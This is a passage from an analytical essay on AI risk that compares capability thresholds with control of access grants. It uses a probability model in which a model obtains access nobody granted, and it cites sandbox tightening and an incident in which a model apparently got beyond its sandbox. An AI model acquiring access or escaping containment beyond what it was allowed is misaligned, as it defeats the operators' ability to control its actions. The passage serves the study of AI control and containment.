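where p is the probability that someone grants the access and e is the probability that a model without a grant gets it anyway. If p is 0.1 and e is 0.01, P(access) is about 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from grants. If e is 0.5, P(access) rises to 0.55, and refusing grants would remove less than a fifth of it. People who focus on capability expect e to rise as models improve. People who focus on grants think good security can keep it low.

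OpenAI's recent decisions fit both views. In August 2026, nearly a month before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which is how a capability threshold should work. It was also tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's definition of the Critical level combines the two views because it describes what a model can do with the right tools and access.

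Absorption bears on some of the premises and not on others.

| Premise | Used to support | Effect of absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous skill is in the weights | Capability thresholds | Strengthens it |
| Someone will equip a capable model | Capability thresholds | Strengthens it, because a thin loop is enough |
| A capable model can get access that nobody granted | Capability thresholds | Some support, because breaking in is itself a long task |
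| A model without tools can only produce text | Control of grants | None |
| Limits outside the model can hold | Control of grants | None directly, but more depends on it |
| People decide what access a model gets | Control of grants | Weakens it for copied weights, which anyone can equip |

For people who focus on capability, the second premise has changed most since 2023. Building a dangerous agent once required both a capable model and a skilled programmer to build a pipeline around it. As the model takes over the programmer's work, fewer people have to cooperate to make the capability usable.

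This shift also strengthens the case for focusing on grants of access. When planning and error recovery were in the harness, a developer could weaken an agent by simplifying its scaffolding. Once the model has absorbed them, access is the main thing an operator can still withhold. Shaket's argument that better models need stronger outside enforcement follows from this.

Training complicates both positions. A model needs access to tools to learn to use them, so developers first grant that access during training, before they know how capable the finished model will be. A threshold that applies only at release would come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process".

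Absorption leaves P(attempt | access) largely undetermined. A model that has learned to plan may use the skill for harm, or it may recognise harm earlier and stop, and the reward can favour either behaviour. Absorption doesn't determine e either. The Hugging Face incident shows that e isn't zero for current models in the sandboxes their developers were using, but a single incident can't show how much e would fall with better sandboxes.
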